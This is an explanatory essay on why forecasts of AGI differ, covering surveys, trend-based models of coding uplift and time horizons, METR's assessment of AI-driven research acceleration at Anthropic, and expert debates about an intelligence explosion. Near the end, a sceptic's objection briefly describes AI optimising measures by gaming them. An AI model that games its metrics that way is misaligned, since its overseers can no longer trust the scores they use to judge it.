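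Experiments show that wording matters. It can produce the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL among people who publish AI research, so it can presumably have a large effect on everyone else's answers too. But a detailed definition doesn't always fix the problem. Bryson Gillette supplied one, and half of its respondents still expected expert-level AI within two years.

### Are people just guessing?

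Some respondents probably click through long surveys without thinking much about each answer. To check whether this had distorted LEAP's results, Murphy and colleagues compared members of the public who had forecast accurately in other studies with those who had forecast poorly. Neither group systematically expected more progress than the other. If careless answers explained the public's slower forecasts, the poor forecasters should have expected less progress. This is useful evidence against that explanation, but it comes from comparing existing groups, not from an experiment.

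The public's 50% forecast for FrontierMath still looks a little suspicious, because 50% is what someone might well say if they had no idea.

Ordinary polls show stronger signs of guessing. In spring 2026, YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 Americans how AI compares with professionals at 15 abilities, then how capable they thought it would be at the same things in a decade. For creating software, 34% said AI was already better than professionals, and 37% said it would be better in ten years. For translation, the figure fell from 47% now to 45% in ten years. Hardly anyone can believe that AI will get worse at translating, so people probably just gave much the same ratings when the list reappeared.

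YouGov (2025) asked about the same abilities the previous August and found much larger differences. For software, 29% said AI was already better and 44% said it would be in ten years. For translation, the figures were 42% and 57%. That survey, however, asked about the future first. The fall from 44% to 37% for software might mean that Americans became more sceptical about AI's future, but the change in question order could easily have produced it too.

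### Do people distrust what AI companies say?

According to Murphy and colleagues, the heads of leading AI companies predict human-level or superhuman AI between 2026 and 2029. People who distrust these companies might treat such predictions as advertising and give later dates.

The Future of Life Institute cites a Pew finding that 59% of Americans have little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. But doubting that a company will behave responsibly is different from doubting that its product will work, and some people fear AI companies because they expect the products to work. Most of LEAP's experts also reject the company heads' dates, so disbelief in those dates can't by itself explain why the public's forecasts are later than the experts'.

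The evidence for this explanation is therefore weak. Researchers could test it directly by showing all participants the same forecast, telling half that it came from an AI company and half that it came from a university, and then asking when they expect AGI.

### Beliefs about when and beliefs about whether AI will be good

LEAP's answers show that optimism about AI and short timelines do not always go together. In the spring of 2026, 57.5% of experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. The superforecasters were the most optimistic, at 69.8%, although they expected AI to be slightly less important than the experts did.

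Experts and the public also disagree more about some effects of AI than others. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that 72.7% of experts thought AI would make people better at solving problems, compared with 48.6% of the public. About two-thirds of each group expected AI to make people worse at forming personal relationships.

Many people expect superhuman AI to be developed even though they don't want it. In the poll by Bryson Gillette, 64% thought that nobody should develop it until it is proven safe, or ever, but 67% thought that somebody would. The firm also scored respondents on how much they knew about what AI can already do. Those who knew more were more likely both to expect superhuman AI and to worry about it. Among high scorers, 77% expected it to be developed, compared with 54% of low scorers, and 79% saw the possible extinction of humanity as a good reason not to develop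 it, compared with 48% of low scorers.

Poll questions about the pace of AI can blur the difference between when people expect AGI and how they feel about AI. In early summer 2026, YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly. Someone who expects AGI next year could agree, and so could someone who doesn't expect it before 2060 but dislikes what chatbots are doing to schools.

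## How do trend-based models arrive at dates as early as 2027?

The AI Futures Project's basic method is to take a quantity that has been growing steadily, estimate how much further it must grow before AI reaches a milestone, and calculate how long that will take. The project publishes its model and each forecaster's inputs, so anyone can check which assumptions lead to 2027, whereas few survey respondents explain how they chose a date.

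Until the summer of 2026, the group relied on time horizons to estimate when the automated coder, the narrowest of its milestones, would arrive. It then added coding uplift and company revenue. The model ties all three measures to **effective compute**, which combines the computing power used to train an AI with software improvements that get more out of the same chips. If a company doubles its computing power and makes its training methods twice as efficient, effective compute rises fourfold.

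### Extending the time horizon

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo lowered two inputs. He cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and his estimate of the horizon an automated coder would need from three years of human work to one.

A rough calculation of these changes' effect starts from METR's figure of 3.1 hours for the Mythos preview in May 2026. A working year is about 2,000 hours, so the horizon has to grow 645-fold to reach one year, which takes 9.3 doublings. At four months each, that is 37 months, which puts the automated coder in June 2029. The old inputs, a three-year requirement and a 5.5-month doubling time, require 10.9 doublings and give May 2031. Most of the difference comes from the doubling time, since the shorter requirement saves only 1.6 doublings.

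The doubling time has shortened. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. If the recent pace is a temporary burst and 210 days is the better guide, the same calculation gives a date in late 2031.

Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, which is earlier than the rough calculation gives. One likely reason is that the time horizon may grow faster than exponentially. AI might need several new skills to go from one-hour to two-hour tasks, but hardly any to go from one-year to two-year tasks. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the 9.3 doublings take 25 months instead of 37, which gives June 2028. On that assumption the horizon also becomes infinite after 40 months, meaning that AI would no longer do worse on longer tasks. These results depend heavily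 on the 10% figure, which nobody can measure well.

By August, Lifland and colleagues thought that the method had "huge weaknesses". Forecasters disagree strongly about how far the trend will bend upwards. It is also unclear what horizon, if any finite one, would be enough for an automated coder.

Another problem is that METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside two AI companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Other figures from OpenAI show a similar gap. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, whereas METR's tests had put another company's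 model at 80% success on tasks of about that length half a year earlier. OpenAI's agents also fail 75% of complex coding tasks related to running its models.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. If the horizon for real work is growing as fast as the one for benchmarks, it will reach any given length 20 months later, so the gap delays the automated coder without ruling it out this decade. Naam's more damaging finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that continues, the gap will keep widening, though four months is a short time to measure a trend.

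### Extending coding uplift

Uplift is the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, so at 2x, engineers code twice as fast. Lifland and colleagues now give uplift more weight than the time horizon or revenue, because the uplift an automated coder would provide is easier to estimate than the length of the tasks it could complete.

The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. The 1 comes off because an uplift of 1x means that AI makes no difference. The number of months until the automated coder is:

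doubling time × log₂[(required uplift − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)]

In August 2026, Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2x, the doubling time at 5 months and the required uplift at 20x. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the automated coder arrives in about May 2028. The table below changes one input at a time.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Required uplift | Automated coder |
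|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | November 2027 |
| 2x | 7 months | 20x | February 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | September 2027 |
| 1.5x | 5 months | 20x | October 2028 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | April 2030 |
| 2x | 5 months | 10x | December 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 100x | May 2029 |

Raising the required uplift from 20x to 100x delays the automated coder by only a year, because steady doubling soon makes up the difference. The doubling time matters more, because it multiplies the number of doublings needed. The present uplift has little effect unless it is close to 1x, when a small error in estimating it can mean several extra doublings. Every date in the table falls before mid-2030, which helps to explain why people who accept steady doubling expect short timelines even when they disagree about the inputs.

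Kokotajlo's published median for the automated coder was November 2027, six months earlier than the simple calculation gives. In the full model, uplift eventually grows faster than exponentially as AI takes over the remaining coding tasks, and AI also speeds up the research that improves it. The full model requires more uplift than the simple calculation, typically 32x, but that adds only a few months.

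### Can people tell how much AI speeds them up?

The doubling time came largely from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose estimates of their own coding uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. Uplift minus 1 therefore went from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months. Eli Lifland and colleagues lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the Mythos preview was further ahead than Anthropic's usual trend would predict. Kokotajlo lengthened it again, to five months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who had the impression that uplift had been growing more slowly.

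There are good reasons to doubt the surveys. METR (2026) reviewed the survey that Anthropic cited in its February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about overall risk because of its small sample, coarse answer options and poor framing. METR also found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the later 4x figure, Redwood Research asked what the survey question was and how long people had spent answering it.

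Lifland and colleagues accept that Anthropic's staff probably overestimate their uplift, but argue that this matters less than it seems. If staff always report three times the true value of uplift minus 1, the level is wrong but the doubling time is right. This holds only if the exaggeration stays constant, and it may grow as the tools become more exciting to use. Suppose the early answer of 1.25x was accurate and the true figure seven months later was 1.5x instead of 4x. Uplift minus 1 would then have doubled only once in seven months. The formula gives September 2029 with 1.5x and a seven-month doubling time as inputs.

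A METR survey from the spring gives another way to check the forecast's inputs. Respondents said AI had raised the value of their work by 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x in March 2027 (METR, 2026). For the gain above 1x, the first rise implies a doubling time of seven months, and the expected rise implies about 20 months. Extending these rates to 20x gives August 2028 and mid-2033. The comparison is loose because the value of someone's work usually rises by less than their speed. Still, the respondents evidently didn't expect the steady doubling that the forecast assumes.

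Records of what people produce avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that eight times as much code would still imply that researchers' total output had more than doubled. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, which is doubtful when an AI writes it. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the calculation.

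OpenAI has published similar measures of its own researchers' code and experiments. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it wrote that overall progress probably won't keep up with these measures, because AI research has many potential bottlenecks. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Extending revenue, and combining the methods

Revenue is a useful measure because companies count it carefully. Lifland and colleagues found that the leading AI company's revenue had grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. They then guessed how much revenue that company would have when the automated coder arrived.

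Suppose revenue has to grow 30-fold from its August 2026 level. At Anthropic's recent rate of 10x a year, that would take until February 2028. The forecasters expected growth to slow and used 5x to 7x a year. At 6x, the date is July 2028, and at 3.5x, which is closer to OpenAI's rate, it is May 2029.

Revenue can also appear to accelerate when nothing about AI has changed. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) reports that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8x in early 2026. But OpenAI was growing at 3x to 4x a year throughout, and Anthropic at 10x. If two companies start with equal revenue and grow at 3.5x and 10x a year, their combined revenue grows 6.75x in the first year and 8.3x in the second, because the faster company makes up more of the total. Revenue also depends on prices and on how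 many chips a company can spare for customers, and neither is much evidence of whether AI can replace a software engineer.

Each forecaster weights the three methods and mixes the resulting probabilities. Suppose someone gives uplift a weight of 50%, time horizons 30% and revenue 20%, and the methods yield chances of 60%, 40% and 50% for an automated coder by the end of 2028. The combined chance is 52%. Because forecasters mix probabilities rather than average dates, the forecast keeps the possibility that progress may take decades, even if only one method includes it.

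Kokotajlo was struck that the three methods gave almost the same date, and this made him somewhat more confident. But the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three use the same assumptions about how fast effective compute will grow. If those assumptions are wrong, all three dates will be wrong in the same direction. The forecasters also chose many inputs by judgement and acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favoured values that fitted what they already believed.

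The forecasters then adjust the results for things the model leaves out. Lifland moved the date later because the model might contain mistakes and doesn't treat shortages of training data separately. Brendan Halstead thought the model's 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 was too confident and cut it to 60%.

Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for the automated coder have moved earlier with each revision:

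| Forecast made | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| Spring 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The December 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model had, according to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). This was in large part because the forecasters had become less optimistic about how much AI would speed up AI research before it could do all the coding. Eleven months later, evidence from inside Anthropic suggested that they had overcorrected.

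### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, a small METR team examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on computing power, staffing, AI use and the performance of unreleased models. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

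The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure. Other reasonable analyses of the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

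The estimate also depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI) that it was about 1.7 before METR added recent internal models. Those models made it much harder to believe that the Mythos preview was a single jump in an otherwise steady trend, which someone relying on public releases could still have argued.

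METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it, though other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025. It also found that AI could not yet make very important contributions to the core parts of model training on its own, so AI was apparently speeding up human researchers a great deal without replacing them.

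Readers can't check the 80% and have to rely on METR's judgement, because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other AI developers, which is a good reason. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. During the process, one member of the team received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

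Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of the same report had a central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. This is evidence that METR read the data much as Anthropic did, but it isn't independent confirmation, since both used Anthropic's data.

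Like time horizons, the benchmarks are limited because most of their tasks are well specified. METR therefore restricted its conclusion to such tasks and said that the connection with broader abilities was uncertain. Anthropic's models also now score so highly on many of the benchmarks that further progress is hard to measure.

### How much faster must the researchers be?

If the rate of progress rises from 1 to 1.9 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI adds about 0.7 to the old rate. Lifland and colleagues therefore estimate that AI speeds progress up to 1.7 times the old rate. With METR's all-developer estimate of 1.4 instead of 1.9, the same calculation gives only 1.3.

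Speeding up overall progress by 1.7x is much harder than making researchers 1.7 times as productive. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, using a doubling of progress as the example. (Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence.)

Progress in effective compute comes partly from more training compute and partly from better software. If each normally supplies half, and training compute keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for overall progress to be twice as fast, because 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If software normally supplies two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

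Improving software takes both research labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes the two matter about equally, so the rate of software progress depends on the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experimental compute. With experimental compute on its old trend, doubling the rate of progress takes four times as much labour, and tripling it takes nine times as much. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which happens sooner when progress is faster. After allowing for this, Cotra estimates a labour uplift of very roughly 10x.

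In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12x. Cotra considers this a surprisingly good match, but Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, thinks such numbers are implausible, because even a 7x speed-up would mean that Anthropic would rather lose 98% of its researchers than its best AI models. The 98% comes from the square-root rule. If a company needs four times as many people to work twice as fast, making everyone seven times faster is worth having 49 times as many people, so losing the models would be like keeping only one forty-ninth of the researchers, or about 2%.

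Tadepalli compares this with a survey in which OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep using its best models instead of the older GPT-5.2. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, which by the same rule implies a speed-up of only about 1.3x. This is probably a better question than "how many times faster are you?", because it makes people consider a concrete trade. But the 1.3x figure excludes whatever speed-up GPT-5.2 already provided, so the full speed-up must be larger. OpenAI's experience may also differ from Anthropic's.

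Tadepalli's other explanation is experimental compute, the computing power that Anthropic uses to try out ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but not faster growth in experimental compute. A company whose researchers have become much more productive has good reason to give them more chips. By Cotra's square-root rule, if experimental compute is twice its expected level, tripling software progress takes 4.5 times as much labour instead of nine. This objection seems to weaken the 80% figure more than the 1.9, since the models have improved just as fast whatever the cause. The cause still matters for the forecast because a company can't keep doubling its supply of chips as easily as it can copy an AI.

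### From an acceleration to 2027

Before METR's assessment, Kokotajlo had the shortest timelines in the AI Futures Project, giving a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Five days after the assessment came out, all the group's forecasters expected one in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. They named the assessment as the biggest reason for the change.

They used several methods, most of which extend a single trend:

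| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of labour uplift | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect of each ECI point on research speed | July or December 2027 |
| Simple model of AI improving AI, by the researcher Tom Davidson | Some time in 2027 |
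| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match a 1.7x acceleration | February 2027 |

If research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, the forecast is 2027 even without further acceleration, so it doesn't depend entirely on a feedback loop. However, METR's critics dispute that rate.

To get the February 2027 date, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times with different inputs and kept only the runs in which AI was speeding up progress by 1.7x in November 2026. Such runs were rare. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive in the group, the model's probability of a speed-up that large had been under 4%. Because AI improves exceptionally fast in the runs they kept, those runs reach the next milestone soon. When the forecasters also required a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026, the dates moved later.

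Keeping only those runs treats the 1.7x figure as certain, which METR does not. Suppose someone starts with a 4% chance that the acceleration is at least 1.7x, and thinks an assessment like METR's would report such a figure 80% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it weren't. The report should then raise their estimate to 25%. Someone with less faith in the original model could reasonably go much higher. The forecasters' final dates are later in 2027 than February.

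The result had less than a 4% chance under the model, which is also a reason to trust the model less. Lifland and colleagues looked for what had gone wrong but reached no firm conclusion. Perhaps AI that can do nearly all coding helps more than they had assumed, in which case the next milestone is close. Their August forecasts may have been about right if METR's estimate is too high. Mowshowitz, who also expects very fast progress, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

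### What if the acceleration compounds?

Better AI speeds up AI researchers, who then build better AI sooner. Cotra's simplest extrapolation assumes that this feedback keeps compounding, and it reaches superintelligence within a year.

A toy example shows how such a short date is possible. Suppose Anthropic now makes as much progress in 12 months as it used to make in two years, and its speed doubles each time it makes that much progress. The first such block of progress takes 12 months, the second six, and the third three. The formula gives unlimited progress within two years, which is impossible, but AI might pass every human expert well before the formula breaks down.

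If each block makes research only 25% faster, the blocks take 12 months, then 9.6, then 7.7, and in two years Anthropic makes as much progress as it would have made in about four and a half years at the old pace. If new ideas become harder to find at the same rate as AI speeds up the search for them, the pace stays where it is, and two years bring four years' worth of progress. One year of growth at somewhere between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old rate is too little evidence to show which of these scenarios is closest to the truth.

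Computing power could also limit the feedback. Suppose an experiment takes one week to design and code and three weeks to run. Even an AI that did its part instantly would cut the total only from four weeks to three, a speed-up of 1.33x. Cotra's square-root rule is more optimistic because it assumes that extra labour can always make up for scarce chips. This is partly true, since good researchers run smaller experiments and abandon bad ones early, but there must be some limit. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The details of the bottlenecks METR examined are redacted.

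The forecast of a 35–65% chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 also depends on AI going from superhuman AI research to mastery of virtually all intellectual work. In the AI Futures Model, a superhuman AI researcher makes this happen by doing more AI research. Tadepalli objects that METR's assessment provides no evidence for this step, and that progress might stall for lack of data from other fields. AI research is unusually convenient for an AI to learn because a computer can run the experiments and score the results. A superhuman AI researcher might find ways to learn from far fewer examples, which would make the shortage of data less important. But it might still have to wait for feedback from the outside world, such as a tax authority's response to its tax advice.

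## Why do well-informed experts still disagree by decades?

Experts disagree by decades partly because they answer different questions and partly because some answered before the evidence from autumn 2026 came out. But most of the gap seems to come from a real dispute about whether AI will soon speed up its own development enough to overtake people at everything else.

Comparing forecasts of similar events gives a better measure of the gap. The AI Futures Project's 2027 date is for a superhuman AI researcher, which is much narrower than AGI. Its forecasters gave top-expert-dominating AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, so 2028 is a fair guess at their typical median for that. The LEAP experts' median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century. Without that assumption, which Lifland and colleagues don't make, the LEAP date is about 2057. The gap is therefore about 29 years, rather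 than the 23 years between the headline dates.

### Splitting up the gap

| Cause | Years it could plausibly explain |
|---|---|
| LEAP's stricter milestone and cost limit | 0 to 5 |
| Waiting for LEAP's panel to agree | 1 to 4 |
| The AI Futures Project's assumption of no deliberate slowdown | 1 to 3 |
| LEAP's earlier survey date | 1 to 7 |
| Disagreement about AI progress | The remaining 10 to 26 |

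These ranges are rough judgements, and the four smaller causes are unlikely all to be at the top of theirs.

A few stubborn occupations could hold up LEAP's milestone for years. The cost limit probably matters less. Suppose the first system that is good enough costs 100 times as much as human labour. Its price then has to fall 20-fold to meet LEAP's limit of five times. That takes about 16 months if prices fall tenfold a year, and just under three years if they fall threefold. But LEAP's AGI also needs less skill than top-expert-dominating AI, so the two milestones may be about equally hard. (A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's article mentions "top human performance", though panellists presumably answered the version that only requires beating the 90th percentile.)

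Panellists might take a year or two to agree that AGI exists, or longer if they argue about obscure occupations. Some of the 20% chance that they won't agree before 2100 may also reflect doubts about the panel. If five of those 20 percentage points come from such doubts, removing them brings the overall median forward from 2057 to 2055. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal recommended also asking panellists directly about AI progress, to separate their beliefs about AI from their views of the panel.

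The LEAP experts also had to allow for treaties, regulation and anything else that might slow AI down. A 25% chance of a ten-year delay, for example, would add two and a half years to a typical expert's average date for AGI.

The effect of the survey date is the hardest of the four to estimate. LEAP's survey closed on 11 May, six months before METR published its assessment of Anthropic. Researchers brought their HLMI date forward by 13 years between two AI Impacts surveys, a period in which ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Yet the LEAP experts raised their estimate of AI's importance only slightly over the nine months to May. Asking the panel the same question again would show how much of the gap is due to the survey date.

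Disagreements over how to define AGI are hard to separate from disagreements over how fast AI will improve. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, would say that a strict definition adds only months to the forecast, because a superhuman AI researcher will soon produce an AI that can do accountancy too. Someone who doesn't expect one might think the same definition adds ten years. An analyst therefore can't correct for the definition by subtracting the same amount of time from everyone's forecast.

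Some of the remaining gap may also come from how people ask the question. Sarma and colleagues report that framing can move dates by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. But LEAP asks for a year, and people asked for probabilities usually imply later dates, so switching LEAP to probabilities would probably widen the gap.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Real disagreement is easier to see when two people answer the same question on the same day. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), published on 27 November, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought together Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher who has long argued for later dates. They disagreed most about how likely an intelligence explosion is to produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put the chance at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.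 Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI companies would fully automate AI research in 2027, though it might take until 2028 or 2029. He thought progress would then probably speed up a great deal. AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does to learn the same thing, would "melt away relatively quickly".

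Erdil doubted that a software-only singularity was likely. In that scenario, AIs keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips and data, and each improvement helps them find the next, so progress goes very far before it stops. This might produce ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give this more than a 10–20% chance over the next three years.

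Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than that. Both thought that the difference between their probabilities wasn't huge. It may seem odd that their dates are more than a decade apart, but a median can magnify a modest disagreement. Suppose everyone agrees that, if there is no explosion by the end of 2028, AGI is equally likely to arrive in any year from 2030 to 2059. Their medians then depend only on how likely they think the explosion is:

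| Chance of an explosion by the end of 2028 | Median date for AGI |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2045 |
| 20% | 2041 |
| 40% | 2035 |
| 55% | Before 2029 |

For example, someone at 20% needs another 30 percentage points to reach 50%. The other 80% is spread evenly over the later years, so the median comes three-eighths of the way through them, in 2041. This calculation isn't Erdil's, but the result is close to Erdil's 2040. Moving from 40% to 55% is only a small change of mind, but it makes the median more than six years earlier. Experts whose dates are decades apart may therefore disagree less than the dates suggest.

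In 2025, Erdil told Patel that AI able to do "literally everything" a remote worker can do would arrive around 2045. Full automation sounds at least as demanding, so Erdil's timeline also seems to have shortened, by at least five years. If the LEAP experts' timelines have shortened as much since the spring, their conditional median is now around 2045.

The two also gave forecasts for 2027. According to Patel, Kokotajlo expects superintelligence. Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, an online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at roughly human speed. Suppose Kokotajlo gives superintelligence in 2027 a 50% chance and Erdil gives it 10%. If it arrives, that would be strong evidence for Kokotajlo's view, because it was five times as likely on his view as on Erdil's. If it doesn't, that would be much weaker evidence for Erdil's view, because that outcome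 was only 1.8 times as likely on his view as on Kokotajlo's.

### Measured trends or past technologies?

The case for 2027 relies mainly on extending trends. Sarma and colleagues think some of these trends have predictive value, particularly the growth of computing power and how regularly models improve as companies make them larger. But a trend that fits the past well can still be consistent with very different futures, as the disputes over the time horizon show.

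People with longer timelines often put more weight on the abilities AI still lacks and on how earlier technologies developed. Erdil defended this view in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a conversation with Matthew Barnett, then a colleague at the research group. They used US economic growth above 5% a year as the milestone. *Summary of Epoch’s AI timelines podcast* gives Erdil's median as about 2055 to 2060 and lists his reasons, including slow progress in common sense, acting independently and routine physical tasks. The last is an example of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people find easy, such as picking up a cup, are often very hard for machines. Metacast's *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, a summary of Erdil's 2025 interview, adds that AI may need more hardware and complementary innovations before it can transform the economy.

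It is hard to know which past technology to compare AI with. Most could not help invent their own successors, whereas Kokotajlo expects AI to do so. The historical argument also looks stronger when the milestone is economic growth, because growth depends on adoption as well as invention. It is much weaker against forecasts about what happens inside one AI company. The trend-based argument works best for abilities that people have measured for years, so it is less useful for common sense, which nobody has tracked well.

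### Does success on checkable tasks carry over?

AI has improved fastest at tasks that a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test. Until recently, Dwarkesh Patel doubted that this would be enough. In the introduction to *Ryan Greenblatt*, an interview from August 2026, he still expected shortages of computing power and of data from human experts to hold AI back. *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Ryan Greenblatt* quotes Patel asking how AI could learn to do what Henry Kissinger or Steve Jobs did without "the relevant world data". Models became good at coding by practising on coding problems, but there is no equivalent set of problems for diplomacy.

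By late November, Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. Patel (2026) argues in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that AI needs to master only AI research directly, because better AI methods tend to help with everything else. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, but it also turned out to be good at generating text and images. Researchers can also check progress in AI in many ways, such as measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game.

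Patel and Princeton student Jerry Han also studied why pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, improved between 2019 and 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement than better model designs did. The data improved mainly because AI researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate it artificially, work that doesn't require expertise in law or medicine. This is evidence against Patel's earlier view, but the study covered only pre-training and public datasets, and human experts may matter more in the later stages of training.

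Cindy Wu, one of the sceptics Patel was replying to, objected that "climbing a metric involves defining it". Wu thinks most of the work of making AGI is turning vague goals into measures that an AI can improve on without gaming them. For example, a company that rewards AI for mastering new video games may get AI that is very good at video games but not much else. Patel replied that real advances show up on many measures at once. Checking many measures makes it harder to be fooled by any one of them, but it doesn't help if they all leave out the same thing. Every measure that gives a quick, clear score leaves out work in which nobody knows for years whether a decision was right.

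Another sceptic, a reader called Jim who uses AI at work every day, wrote, "this is not what I am seeing at all". Patel agreed that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. They disagree about whether narrow progress in AI research will soon change that, and Jim's experience of other work doesn't settle the question.

METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to both sides. It concludes that the abilities AI needs for research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. The difficulty of measurement is a problem for Patel's argument, which depends on good measures.

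### Can research speed up without far more computing power?

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, describes the possible intelligence explosion as a loop. A more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to the total research effort and so produces a still more capable AI. The question is whether each cycle is faster than the last, even without more chips.

Suppose a year's worth of progress gives a company three times as much research labour. Under Cotra's square-root rule, that amounts to 1.73 times as much research effort if experimental compute stays fixed. If the next year's worth of progress takes 1.5 times as much effort as the last, research goes about 15% faster and the loop accelerates. If it takes twice as much, research goes 13% slower and the loop slows down. Nobody can measure these quantities precisely enough to rule out either outcome, so two people can accept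 the same evidence and still disagree about whether there will be an intelligence explosion.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers how much METR's assessment of Anthropic strengthens each link. The link from capability to labour now looks much stronger, because only about two years' worth of progress on benchmarks seems to have let AI supply a lot of extra labour. The link from labour to total effort looks only slightly stronger. Anthropic sped up without faster growth in training compute, which counts against the most extreme view that extra labour barely helps without more chips. But Davidson finds it more plausible that a shortage of chips caps the speed-up at several times today's pace.

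If a cap like that limited progress to five times its normal rate, ten years of progress would take at least two years, instead of the six months in Erdil's example. Some new methods may also work only in very large models, so discovering them would require larger training runs. Davidson's timeline has become much shorter, but he is less confident of an explosion than the AI Futures Project and thinks it "could still go either way".

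### Who else changed their mind in November?

Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and previously led AI safety work at the US government's AI Safety Institute, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down (*Paul Christiano*, Patel, 2026). This is lower than Kokotajlo's estimate but much higher than Erdil's, which covers three years.

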